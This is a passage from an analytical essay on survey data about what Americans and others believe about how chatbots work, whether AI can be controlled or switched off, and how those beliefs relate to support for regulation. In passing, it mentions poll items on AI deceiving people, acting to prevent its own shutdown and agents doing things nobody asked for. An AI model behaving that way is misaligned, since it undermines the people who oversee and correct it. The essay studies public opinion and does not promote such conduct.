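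Regular users did no better than the whole sample on the second question. Of the regular users, 27% chose the right answer, compared with 28% overall, and 44% of them chose the database.

The sample may also have used chatbots more than the public does. In the sample, 58% had tried one, whereas Pew found that only 49% had by February 2026, half a year later. Since chatbot users did better on the question about how AI learns to write, the true share of the public who know the answer could be a little below 39%.

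### How many people were guessing?

Some of the people who chose the right answer must have been lucky. Examiners have a standard correction for this. Suppose that a fraction *k* of people know the answer and that everyone else picks one of *m* options at random. The share who get it right is then p = k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for *k* gives:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, 1/m is 0.25. For how AI learns to write, *k* is (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 19%. For what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question, *k* is (0.28 − 0.25)/0.75, or 4%, so by this estimate very few people in the United States know the answer.

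That conclusion is wrong because the formula assumes that people who didn't know the answer picked at random. If 4% of people had known the answer and the other 96% had picked at random, each of the three wrong answers would have got 24%. They got 45%, 21% and 6%.

The 6% who chose the human in the background let us estimate how many people picked blindly. Someone who picks blindly is as likely to choose that answer as any other, so even if nobody sincerely believed it, at most 24% of the sample (four times 6%) picked blindly. Removing them would take 6 points from each answer, leaving 22% who chose next-word guessing for a reason, 39% who chose the database and 15% who chose the script. The true figure for the right answer is therefore between 22% and 28%, which is low but well above 4%.

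The same reasoning applies to the question about how AI learns to write, if the missing 5% chose a fourth option. At most 20% of respondents could have been guessing at random, so at least 34% had some reason for choosing the right answer and at least 28% had some reason for choosing the answer about programmers' rules.

People may still have only a weak reason for choosing an answer. When they don't know, they usually rule out the silly options and take the most plausible of those left. Someone who has never thought about chatbots might dismiss the hidden human, find the script a bit crude and settle on the database within a few seconds. The 45% therefore includes both people who have long thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and people who formed the idea during the survey. No formula can separate the two groups, but pollsters could do so by asking how sure people are, or by asking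 them the same question again a month later, since people with a settled belief should mostly repeat their answer.

Also, the correction estimates how many people know the right answer, which is slightly different from how many hold one particular wrong belief, the number Ruthenis's argument depends on.

### What a forced choice hides

The four answers to the second question add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know". When Northeastern University (2023) offered that option in a question asking 1,001 American adults for the latest public version of ChatGPT, about 64% chose it. If Searchlight had offered it too, every share in the table would probably have been smaller, including those for the right answers.

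Some of the wrong answers are also partly true. People did write many of the example answers that developers use to fine-tune models, so the 23% who think that people typed in answers are right about a small part of the process. Even "programmers wrote rules" is partly true, now that companies train models on documents describing how they should behave. A well-informed person would still choose the option about huge amounts of text. But someone who has read about Claude's constitution might hesitate, and the survey can't distinguish that person from one who imagines a programmer typing grammar rules.

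The two questions also offer answers that don't match. Someone who thinks programmers wrote rules for composing sentences has no suitable answer to the second question, because such a program would neither fetch its replies from a database nor read them from a script. Since 33% chose the rules and only 21% chose the script, at least 12% of the sample must have chosen the rules and then something other than the script. This doesn't mean they were confused, since they may just have picked the closest answer available.

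Neither question covers the weaker form of the belief, that engineers can read an AI system and make precise changes to it. A person could answer both questions correctly and still believe this. That omission is the survey's biggest gap for the argument about regulation.

### Is "it looks it up" still wrong?

The most common mistake in the survey is the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, though this is now closer to the truth than it used to be. When a current chatbot gets a factual question, the product around the model often runs a web search and adds the pages it finds to the text the model receives. The model then writes an answer, still by predicting one token after another. A user who sees the app list its sources has good reason to think that it looked something up.

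Some systems do consult a database. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the genetic databases of a US government centre. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. On a different test, with questions that need up-to-date facts, adding search results improved GPT-4's accuracy by between 32.6% and 49%.

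The word "exact" is still wrong. A database returns what someone stored in it, the same each time, whereas a chatbot composes its answer. It will usually word the answer differently if someone asks again, and it can misreport the page it has just found. It can also answer without searching, and that answer will sound much the same as one based on a search.

Mishra worries about this belief because people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts may trust it too much. Pew found that searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, at 42%, so people have many chances to make this mistake. Research that Lin cites found that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one, which could explain why regular users did no better than anyone else. Users see only what goes in and what comes out, so a good paraphrase of a web page looks a lot like a retrieved fact.

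How the database answer bears on control is less clear. Someone who pictures a database doesn't think that programmers wrote each reply, so the 45% who gave this answer shouldn't be counted as believing that AI is programmed. They may well think that somebody chose the contents and could delete a bad entry, which would be just as reassuring, but nobody asked them about this.

### Do people know that AI makes things up?

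Searchlight's fourth question was about the word "hallucination", the usual term for an AI system presenting something invented as fact. Just over half (51%) chose the correct meaning, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

Other surveys contradict this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports on a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, three months before Searchlight's. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said that it makes things up at least sometimes.

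*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which 2,519 American adults rated how far they agreed with statements about AI hallucination. Only about 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating". But 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

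People sometimes agree with whatever statement they read, which could inflate those last two figures. But that tendency can't explain why most respondents rejected two false statements. Sixty-eight percent rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and only 9% accepted it. A smaller majority, 51%, rejected the claim that AI always tells the truth if the prompt is good enough.

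So Searchlight's question largely tested vocabulary. Many people who can't define "hallucination" have noticed AI making things up. This also explains why users did no better than non-users at choosing the right meaning (49% compared with 52%). The gap, which Mishra finds surprising, may not be real, because a comparison between two halves of this sample has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The database answer also looks less worrying alongside the other surveys. If 45% of people think AI looks up exact answers and 70% think it makes mistakes at least sometimes, at least 15% must think both. This is only a rough minimum because the figures come from different samples, but plenty of people evidently know that a database can be wrong. Knowing about mistakes also doesn't stop people from trusting AI to some degree. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), which draws on a representative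 sample of 2,002 adults, found that between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trust the accuracy of these models' answers on subjects such as health, elections and the law.

### Other ways of asking

Nobody seems to have repeated the question about programmers' rules in 2026 or asked it of a national sample outside the United States. The British survey was about use, trust and attitudes. The closest thing to a second measurement comes from Eom and colleagues, who asked people whether they agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side.

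This is higher than Searchlight's 33%, and more striking because respondents had just read a description from Eom and colleagues saying that generative AI creates new content by learning patterns from existing data. Either the description made little impression, or people saw no conflict between an AI learning from data and doing only what it is told.

The second possibility is quite likely, since the statement is ambiguous. A person might agree because they think programmers wrote the system's behaviour, or because a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a request. Only the first reason reflects a belief that AI is programmed. The second described most chatbots fairly well until recently, but it fits less well now that AI agents work for hours on a single request and sometimes do things nobody asked for.

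*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used a clearer question. It asked people how language models generate text and offered four answers: by repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, by copying text they have seen, by using search engines, or by following a complex set of strict rules. These options separate rules, copying and searching, which Searchlight's second question combines or omits. But the paper used the question only to check whether people had understood an explanation they had just been given, so the results can't show what the public believes. A pollster could learn a good deal by asking the public the same question with "don't know" as an added option.

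Open-ended questions avoid suggesting an answer. Lin cites Li, Kim and Lou (2026), who used focus groups to piece together ordinary people's theories of how chatbots work and found that these theories shape how people deal with chatbots. Focus groups are good for finding ideas that a pollster wouldn't have thought to list, such as that an image generator merges pictures from the internet, but they are too small to show how common those ideas are. The best design would probably be to ask a national sample to explain in a sentence or two how ChatGPT comes up with an answer, then have coders sort the replies without knowing who gave them.

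### Feeling informed and being informed

Many surveys ask people how much they know instead of testing them, which is easier but makes the results hard to interpret. In Northeastern University's 2023 survey of Americans, 68% agreed that they understood how AI works, based on what they had seen in the media, and only 6% weren't sure. But 55% disagreed that they knew the sources of the data used to build and train AI. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have said that they understood how AI works but didn't know where its training data comes from. Rozenblit and Keil found that people are similarly overconfident about how well they understand zippers.

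Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lets readers compare people's self-ratings with their test scores. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. The test had 16 items on what AI can already do, and 24% of people scored high (12 or more), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low.

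People's ratings of their own AI knowledge were only loosely related to their scores. Among high scorers, 35% said they had a working knowledge of AI, compared with 31% of moderate scorers and 24% of low scorers. People who called themselves advanced or expert often held opinions similar to those of low scorers. For example, 25% of them thought something would prevent the development of AI as capable as human experts, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers.

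The same mismatch appears across age groups. People under 55 were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, and over half of those aged 55 or more said they had only a basic understanding. Yet the older group made up 47% of the high scorers, while the low scorers tended to be younger. In Searchlight's survey, young people did best on how AI learns to write. These two results are compatible because knowing what AI can do is different from knowing how it came to do it, which is a reason not to treat "knowledge of AI" as one thing.

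The test has its own weaknesses. If each item is a yes-or-no question about whether AI can already do something, a person guessing at random would get 8 right on average and would land in the moderate band 56% of the time. A moderate score is therefore little evidence of knowledge, although high scores do suggest it, since only about 4% of guessers would reach 12. Some of the answers are also contested. Fewer than half the respondents matched the firm's answer key on whether AI can deceive people, and fewer still on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who has followed the argument over those fictional blackmail scenarios could reasonably dispute the key.

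Education researchers have built more careful tests of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI is and how it works. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduces one called AICOS, which its developers tested on a varied German-speaking sample. People with a background in computer science scored significantly higher, as would be expected if the test works. Participants as a group rated their own understanding of AI as average.

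*How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compared teachers' self-ratings with their test results. The teachers rated themselves on 15 statements, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and then answered 25 test questions, most of which described a realistic situation at school. Their self-ratings did not match their test results closely, so schools that rely on self-ratings may send the wrong people on training courses.

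Even a good AI literacy test is a poor guide to whether someone thinks AI is programmed. The teachers' test covered four areas: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethics. A teacher could do well on the last three and still believe that programmers wrote the rules AI follows. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test that focuses even more on practical use. It measures how well people outside IT can use AI tools at work, make decisions with them and deal with problems, so a high score reveals almost nothing about how a person thinks the tools were made. To find out whether believing that AI is programmed affects support for regulation, researchers have to look at answers to individual questions, because a total score hides them.

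Studies of learners come closer to showing how people think AI is made, because teachers need to know what pupils believe before they can correct it. By 2023, Bewersdorff and colleagues had enough of these studies to publish a review of myths, misconceptions and preconceptions about AI. Lin cites this review as evidence that informal theories of AI recur. Such studies are better for learning what pupils believe than for estimating how many adults share those beliefs.

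### Experts have their own mistakes

Lin argues that folk theories of AI aren't confined to laypeople. A folk theory, in this sense, is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a technology, and a researcher can hold one alongside an accurate technical account. Lin sorts the common ones about language models into six misconceptions:

- They are just autocomplete.
- They produce the average of the internet.
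- They only memorise their training data.
- They remember everything about a user, or else nothing.
- Fine-tuning is a filter that can come off again.
- They think like humans, or else understand nothing at all.

Each of these beliefs is partly true but blurs a distinction. For example, people who say that chatbots must be bland because they average the internet confuse the text they have seen with everything a model could write. Developers choose settings and fine-tuning that favour safe, generic phrasing, and other choices produce stranger text. People who argue over whether a chatbot remembers them confuse the model with the notes that the product around it stores.

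The first misconception complicates Searchlight's result, because Searchlight counted guessing the next words as the correct answer. That answer correctly describes how a model produces text. Lin objects to people who treat it as the whole story and conclude that the system can't do anything impressive. A survey answer doesn't show which of the two a respondent has in mind, so some of the 28% may have picked the right answer out of contempt for chatbots.

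Lin examines the AI policies that scientific publishers and psychology associations had in April 2026 as evidence that educated people make these mistakes. SAGE, a large academic publisher, and the Association for Psychological Science both warn that a model may reproduce chunks of existing text. Lin thinks this warning encourages people to imagine a lookup table, the picture 45% of Searchlight's respondents chose, and draws attention away from the more common problem of uncredited paraphrase. Both also state that these models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin calls this a strong claim about minds and thinks the policies should set rules about tasks instead.

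The criticism is a bit harsh in places. Models can copy text, and an editor who warns of this may not believe that copying is all they do. Lin's article is also an argument, not a survey, so it can't show how many experts hold any of the six views. It does show that people who know AI comes from training can still be wrong about it in many ways.

None of the six misconceptions is that programmers wrote the rules. People who work with language models seem to know that this is false but to misunderstand what training produces. The fifth misconception, that fine-tuning is a removable filter, comes closest. Someone who believes it knows that nobody wrote the model by hand, but may still expect a company to be able to add or remove one behaviour without changing anything else.

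## What people believe about whether AI can be controlled

Ruthenis's second claim was that people who think AI is programmed assume somebody understands it and can control it. Pollsters asked Americans a lot about control in 2025 and 2026, and few of the answers suggest that people feel reassured. But most of the questions were about what people fear or want, and hardly any were about what they think is true. Someone can want a law requiring AI to be under human control and still believe that it already is.

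The questions also cover different kinds of control. Some are about whether AI could escape human control, and others are about whether companies or governments can keep it under control, whether it should have an off switch, or how much say people have over AI in their own lives. Answers about one kind are weak evidence of what people believe about the others.

### Could AI escape human control?

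In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Taken literally, this result is about as close as any recent poll comes to measuring Ruthenis's second claim.

The sample as a whole was still wary of AI. Only 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, while 53% disagreed, and 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. Since 41.5% believed that generative AI only does what people tell it, and 41.5% and 69.5% add up to 111%, at least 11% of the sample must hold both beliefs. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 29%. The two beliefs are compatible, because a machine that follows careless instructions exactly can do a lot of damage.

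CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Worry about AI ending humanity has become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. It's unlikely that only liberals learned how AI is made in those years, so something else probably explains much of the rise.

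The highest figure comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a US group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In the survey, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed that losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. The question combined two statements, so people who mainly wanted Congress to do something about AI had to accept the part about losing control as well. Unlike most of the institute's policy questions, it also didn't include the strongest objection to the proposal.

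In its autumn 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked about loss of control separately from other dangers. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks, and then rated six risks as reasons not to develop it. The table shows the share who called each risk a good reason, both overall and by respondents' scores on the firm's test about what AI can already do.

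| Risk of superhuman AI | All | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Humanity may go extinct | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Systems improve beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
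| Human society and values are transformed | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

The figures in the first column vary remarkably little. Uncontrollable AI worries people about as much as concentrated power does, and only slightly more than a change in society's values. This suggests that many respondents were expressing a general attitude to superhuman AI rather than weighing each risk. The description they read had also told them that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. Respondents were giving reasons not to build a future machine, so we can learn little from their answers about whether people think anyone controls today's chatbots.

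### Can companies or governments control it?

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents did not rate every goal this highly, as only about half said the same about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China.

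Still, the question was about how important it is for AI to stay under human control. Its wording even slightly suggests that AI is already under control, since it could not otherwise stay that way. A person who believes that engineers control every AI system could therefore answer "extremely important".

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. They also found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

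The results by party make this less clear evidence against the idea that the public thinks somebody competent is in charge. The share with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Both groups were looking at the same technology, so they seem to have been rating the government at least as much as whether anyone can control AI.

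The question about companies has a similar weakness, because "responsibly" refers to how companies behave, not whether they can control AI. People who think a company writes every answer its chatbot gives may still have no confidence that the answers will be good. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a science teacher in Utah who complained that the government is letting AI companies "do whatever they want". The teacher was objecting to companies having too much control, which assumes that they haven't lost it.

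### Can it be switched off?

In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%). People who take an off switch for granted would also agree, so the 86% doesn't show how many voters fear that AI can't be switched off.

The question also did not define "off switch". The institute describes three kinds of control that experts discuss. Authorities could restrict the specialised chips that powerful AI needs, a developer could limit a running model or withdraw access to it, or someone could cut the power or network connection to a data centre. Most respondents probably pictured something like the third.

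There is also some reason to doubt the exact figures. The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people volunteer to join, and found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues found the reverse, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm society compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Ortutay and Sanders also report more concern among the young. The questions differ, but part of the explanation may be careless answers from young people, a known problem with volunteer panels. Young voters were also less likely to support the off switch, at 74%. These problems are unlikely to turn a large majority into a minority.

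Bryson Gillette asked whether AI can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half said that it can. The others could answer that AI would gain the ability in some number of years, that it never would, or that they weren't sure, so they weren't all saying that AI is easy to switch off. Only "never" would imply lasting confidence that people can shut AI down, and even that answer leaves open that a system might try to prevent a shutdown and fail.

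None of these polls asked whether a company could switch off one of its AI systems today if it wanted to. People who said yes would mostly be right, at least about copies that run on the company's own computers. Unlike the belief that programmers write the rules an AI follows, the belief in an off switch is a misconception only when people assume that the switch also works on copies others have downloaded, or that someone is bound to notice the trouble in time to use it.

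### Control in people's own lives

Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how much control they thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. The answers were almost the same in August 2024. The share who said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, when 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% weren't sure.

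These are among the most solid figures on control, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but they are easy to misuse because they concern whether people can keep AI out of their phones, workplaces and search results, not whether its developers can control it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them. A person can feel powerless to avoid these summaries and still believe that engineers at the search company control every word of them.

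In conversation, people shift between kinds of control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He may have meant the trucks, the robots or both, but pollsters would have had to count his answer under one of them.

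### Prompted, chosen and volunteered worries

The share of people who worry about losing control of AI depends heavily on whether the pollster brings it up. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that did. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The average was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every concern except the possibility that AI itself might suffer.

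The ratings also rose and fell together. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Somebody who is very worried about deepfakes is therefore likely to say they are very worried about superintelligence too. This fits the flat column in Bryson Gillette's results. When a pollster asks how worrying a particular danger is, the answer partly reflects how uneasy the person feels about AI in general.

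People express less worry about losing control of AI when they have to compare it with other dangers. In Travis M.'s ranking, misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence and handing more and more control to AI systems ranked lower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters who have to choose lean towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about it falling out of human control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. In Searchlight's survey, 32% named loss of control as a danger.

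The figure drops again when people have to think of the danger themselves. In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. It asked half of its sample to explain their ratings. Of the 1,515 people in that half who had rated the risks as high or very high, 17% gave a reason to do with human control (9% wrote about AI taking over and 8% about people having no control over it). More people (27%) wrote that AI erodes human abilities and connections, mostly by making people lazy or dependent, and 18% mentioned its effect on the accuracy of information.

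Seventeen per cent of 57% is about 10% of all adults. Some of these adults may not have been thinking of runaway machines. One man Pew Research Center quotes under this heading blamed society at least as much as the technology, writing that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI".

The share of Americans who worry about losing control of AI ranges from 10% to 84%, depending on the question format. The 10% figure undercounts people with this worry because respondents gave only their main reason, 16% of those asked wrote nothing, and nobody who rated the risks as medium was included. The 84% figure overstates how many people would ever have raised the worry on their own. These results suggest that most Americans find the idea alarming when they hear it, but only a small minority think of it first.

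People picture different things when they hear the term "AI." Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* reports that about 1 in 10 adults think first of robots or science fiction. Two people may both say they worry about AI escaping control while one is thinking of ChatGPT and the other of a film.

### The people who weren't worried

If believing that AI is programmed reassures people, those who aren't worried should mention it when they explain why. The best evidence on this is a few years old. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The group's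 *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, in which another 1,101 Americans, recruited online, said whether they agreed and briefly explained why. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fit more than one.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
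| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Some of the 30 people in the control group reasoned as Ruthenis expected. One wrote, "I disagree because humans will always have the ability to program AI." Another thought AI will only do "as programed". Rethink Priorities quotes ten comments from this group. Five mention programming, and in one, the person asks why the computer can't just be shut off. The researchers didn't count these ideas separately, so the number of people who gave either reason is unknown, but it can't be much more than 30, which is less than 3% of everyone who took the survey. A few people in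 the group thought instead that regulation or careful handling would keep AI safe, which isn't really a reason to oppose regulating it.

This result counts against Ruthenis's view, but it may understate how many people hold the belief. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made it easy to reply that those are worse. The researchers coded only what people wrote, so they didn't count assumptions that seemed too obvious to mention. They were struck that many people treated "AI isn't a threat yet" as a complete argument. That argument needs another premise, such as that someone would be able to step in later, which is close to what Ruthenis had in mind. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may make up plausible ones afterwards.

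The answers are also dated. One participant dismissed the threat because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. The participants came from Prolific, a website that doesn't provide a representative sample, and the average age of those who disagreed was under 34.

Pew Research Center came close to an update in 2025, when it asked both people who rated the risks of AI as high and people who rated them as low to explain why. Only 5% of adults rated the risks as low, which left 119 people in the half of the sample that got the question, and Pew judged this too few to analyse. If large numbers of Americans feel assured about AI, they aren't calling its risks low. They could be among the 26% who rated the risks as medium or the 11% who weren't sure, but Pew didn't ask either group to explain.

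### Do the same people hold both beliefs?

Testing Ruthenis's second claim properly would require asking the same people how AI is made and whether anyone can control it, then comparing their answers. None of these polls reports such a comparison.

Bryson Gillette's figures seem to be the nearest substitute, although the firm's test covers what AI can do, not where its behaviour comes from. Among high scorers, 77% thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The comparison is somewhat circular, because two of the test's 16 items gave people a point for saying that AI can deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone already inclined to think AI is hard to control would score higher for that reason alone.

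Travis M., however, found practically no relationship between how much participants said they knew about AI and how concerned they were (a rank correlation of −0.06). But self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, one of the researchers says that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

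Without a direct comparison, we can only check whether Ruthenis's claim is compatible with the totals. Searchlight found that 33% of adults think programmers wrote rules for how AI writes. If 84% of people consider the loss of control a serious risk, only 16% don't, so at least 17% must both believe in programmers' rules and worry about losing control. That is at least half of the people who think AI is programmed. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different samples, and it relies on a leading question. If we use Bryson Gillette's 66% instead of the 84%, the people who think AI is programmed and the people who worry about control needn't overlap at all, and a third of the public could be both mistaken about programming and unworried about control.

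More than half of adults rate the risks of AI as high and one in twenty rate them as low, which contradicts the broader claim that most people feel assured. This concern is not only recent, since a majority already agreed with the extinction statement in 2023, the year Ruthenis wrote.

A narrower version could still be true. People may assume that somebody controls the chatbot on their phone while they worry about later AI, and most of the poll questions about losing control mention powerful or superhuman AI. People may also be less worried than they would be if they knew how AI is made, and Ruthenis's third claim requires only that. A poll taken at one moment can't rule it out. The polls do show that few people still need to be persuaded that losing control of AI would be serious. An explanation could make a difference to the many who agree when asked but otherwise seldom think about it.

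## How beliefs about AI relate to support for regulation

The same belief about whether AI can be controlled can lead some people to want more regulation and others to want less. Ruthenis, however, expected people who learn that nobody fully understands AI to worry more and then support regulation.

| Belief about control | A reason to want rules | A reason not to bother |
|---|---|---|
| Developers control what AI does | Companies choose what it does, so hold them to rules | Experts have it in hand, so no rules are needed |
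| Nobody can fully control AI | It is dangerous, so restrict it | It can't be controlled, so rules are futile |

A good explanation of training moves people from the top row towards the bottom one. This increases support for regulation only if people who felt reassured become alarmed without also becoming resigned. A man who blames OpenAI for every bad answer ChatGPT gives him already wants rules. After the explanation he might want tests before release instead of fines afterwards, but he would still tell a pollster that AI needs regulation. He might also conclude that nobody can do anything about the problem, and stop supporting regulation.

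The large surveys on regulation have mostly asked about fear, trust and general knowledge of AI, not about where people think its behaviour comes from. They can therefore test only the later steps of Ruthenis's argument.

### Fear that AI will become uncontrollable

In June 2023 the polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over on behalf of the federal government. It asked how much they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and what they thought of the European Union's planned AI law. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, turned the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the ones that directly depend on it, with a table of probabilities for each. Researchers can fix one answer and see how the probabilities of the others change,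 so the percentages below are the model's estimates, not raw counts.

About 40% of respondents strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30% somewhat agreed. Strong agreement was more common among those who thought the EU's law was not strict enough (59.8%) than among those who thought it was appropriate (28.7%).

Support for having legal requirements at all was a different matter, because 90% of the sample wanted them. The model's main path from fear to that support runs through opinions of the EU law. One can follow it by taking the share of fearful people who hold each opinion of the law and multiplying by the support for legal requirements among people with that opinion. For people with the strong fear this gives:

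0.478 × 0.934 + 0.353 × 0.922 + 0.088 × 0.729 + 0.082 × 0.876 ≈ 0.91

The four terms represent people who think the law is not strict enough, those who think it is appropriate, those who think it is too strict, and those who don't know. The last column here also gives this sum for the other levels of fear.

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU law not strict enough | Wants legal requirements for AI |
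|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |

Even Germans who had no fear of losing control of AI overwhelmingly wanted rules for it. The most fearful people were about three times as likely as the least fearful to want a stricter law, but only about 3 percentage points more likely to want legal requirements.

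Cremaschi and colleagues express the same contrast with Sobol indices, which are supposed to give the share of variation in one answer explained by another. They report 87.7% for fear and opinions of the EU law, and 0.4% for fear and support for legal requirements. The contrast is sound, but the figures are too large to be literal shares. For example, they report that opinions of the EU law account for 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements, but applying their formula to their tables gives about 4.5%.

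It is also not entirely clear what people meant by "not strict enough". Only 23% had heard of the EU's law, which was still a proposal, but just 8% said they didn't know what to think of it. Most people were judging a law that was new to them, so many may simply have been repeating that AI made them uneasy.

Later surveys also found that people who see more danger want more regulation. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American citizens in early 2026 whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. Overall, 65% said too little. That share was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, and 43% even among those who expected it to be very positive. The 43% figure is less certain because the very positive group made up only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people.

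The broadest evidence comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, with country averages from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. After adjusting for age, education, income, country and several attitudes, people who saw AI as more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who chose the midpoint between risk and opportunity scored 0.21 points lower than the opportunity group. Some of them probably just chose the midpoint on both questions.

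Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), source (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). Aiming at safety made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who called AI's consequences for society unpredictable. People who gave that answer may still believe AI can be controlled, since a person can find it impossible to predict what AI will do to the job market while believing that engineers control every system.

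### The people who trust the developers

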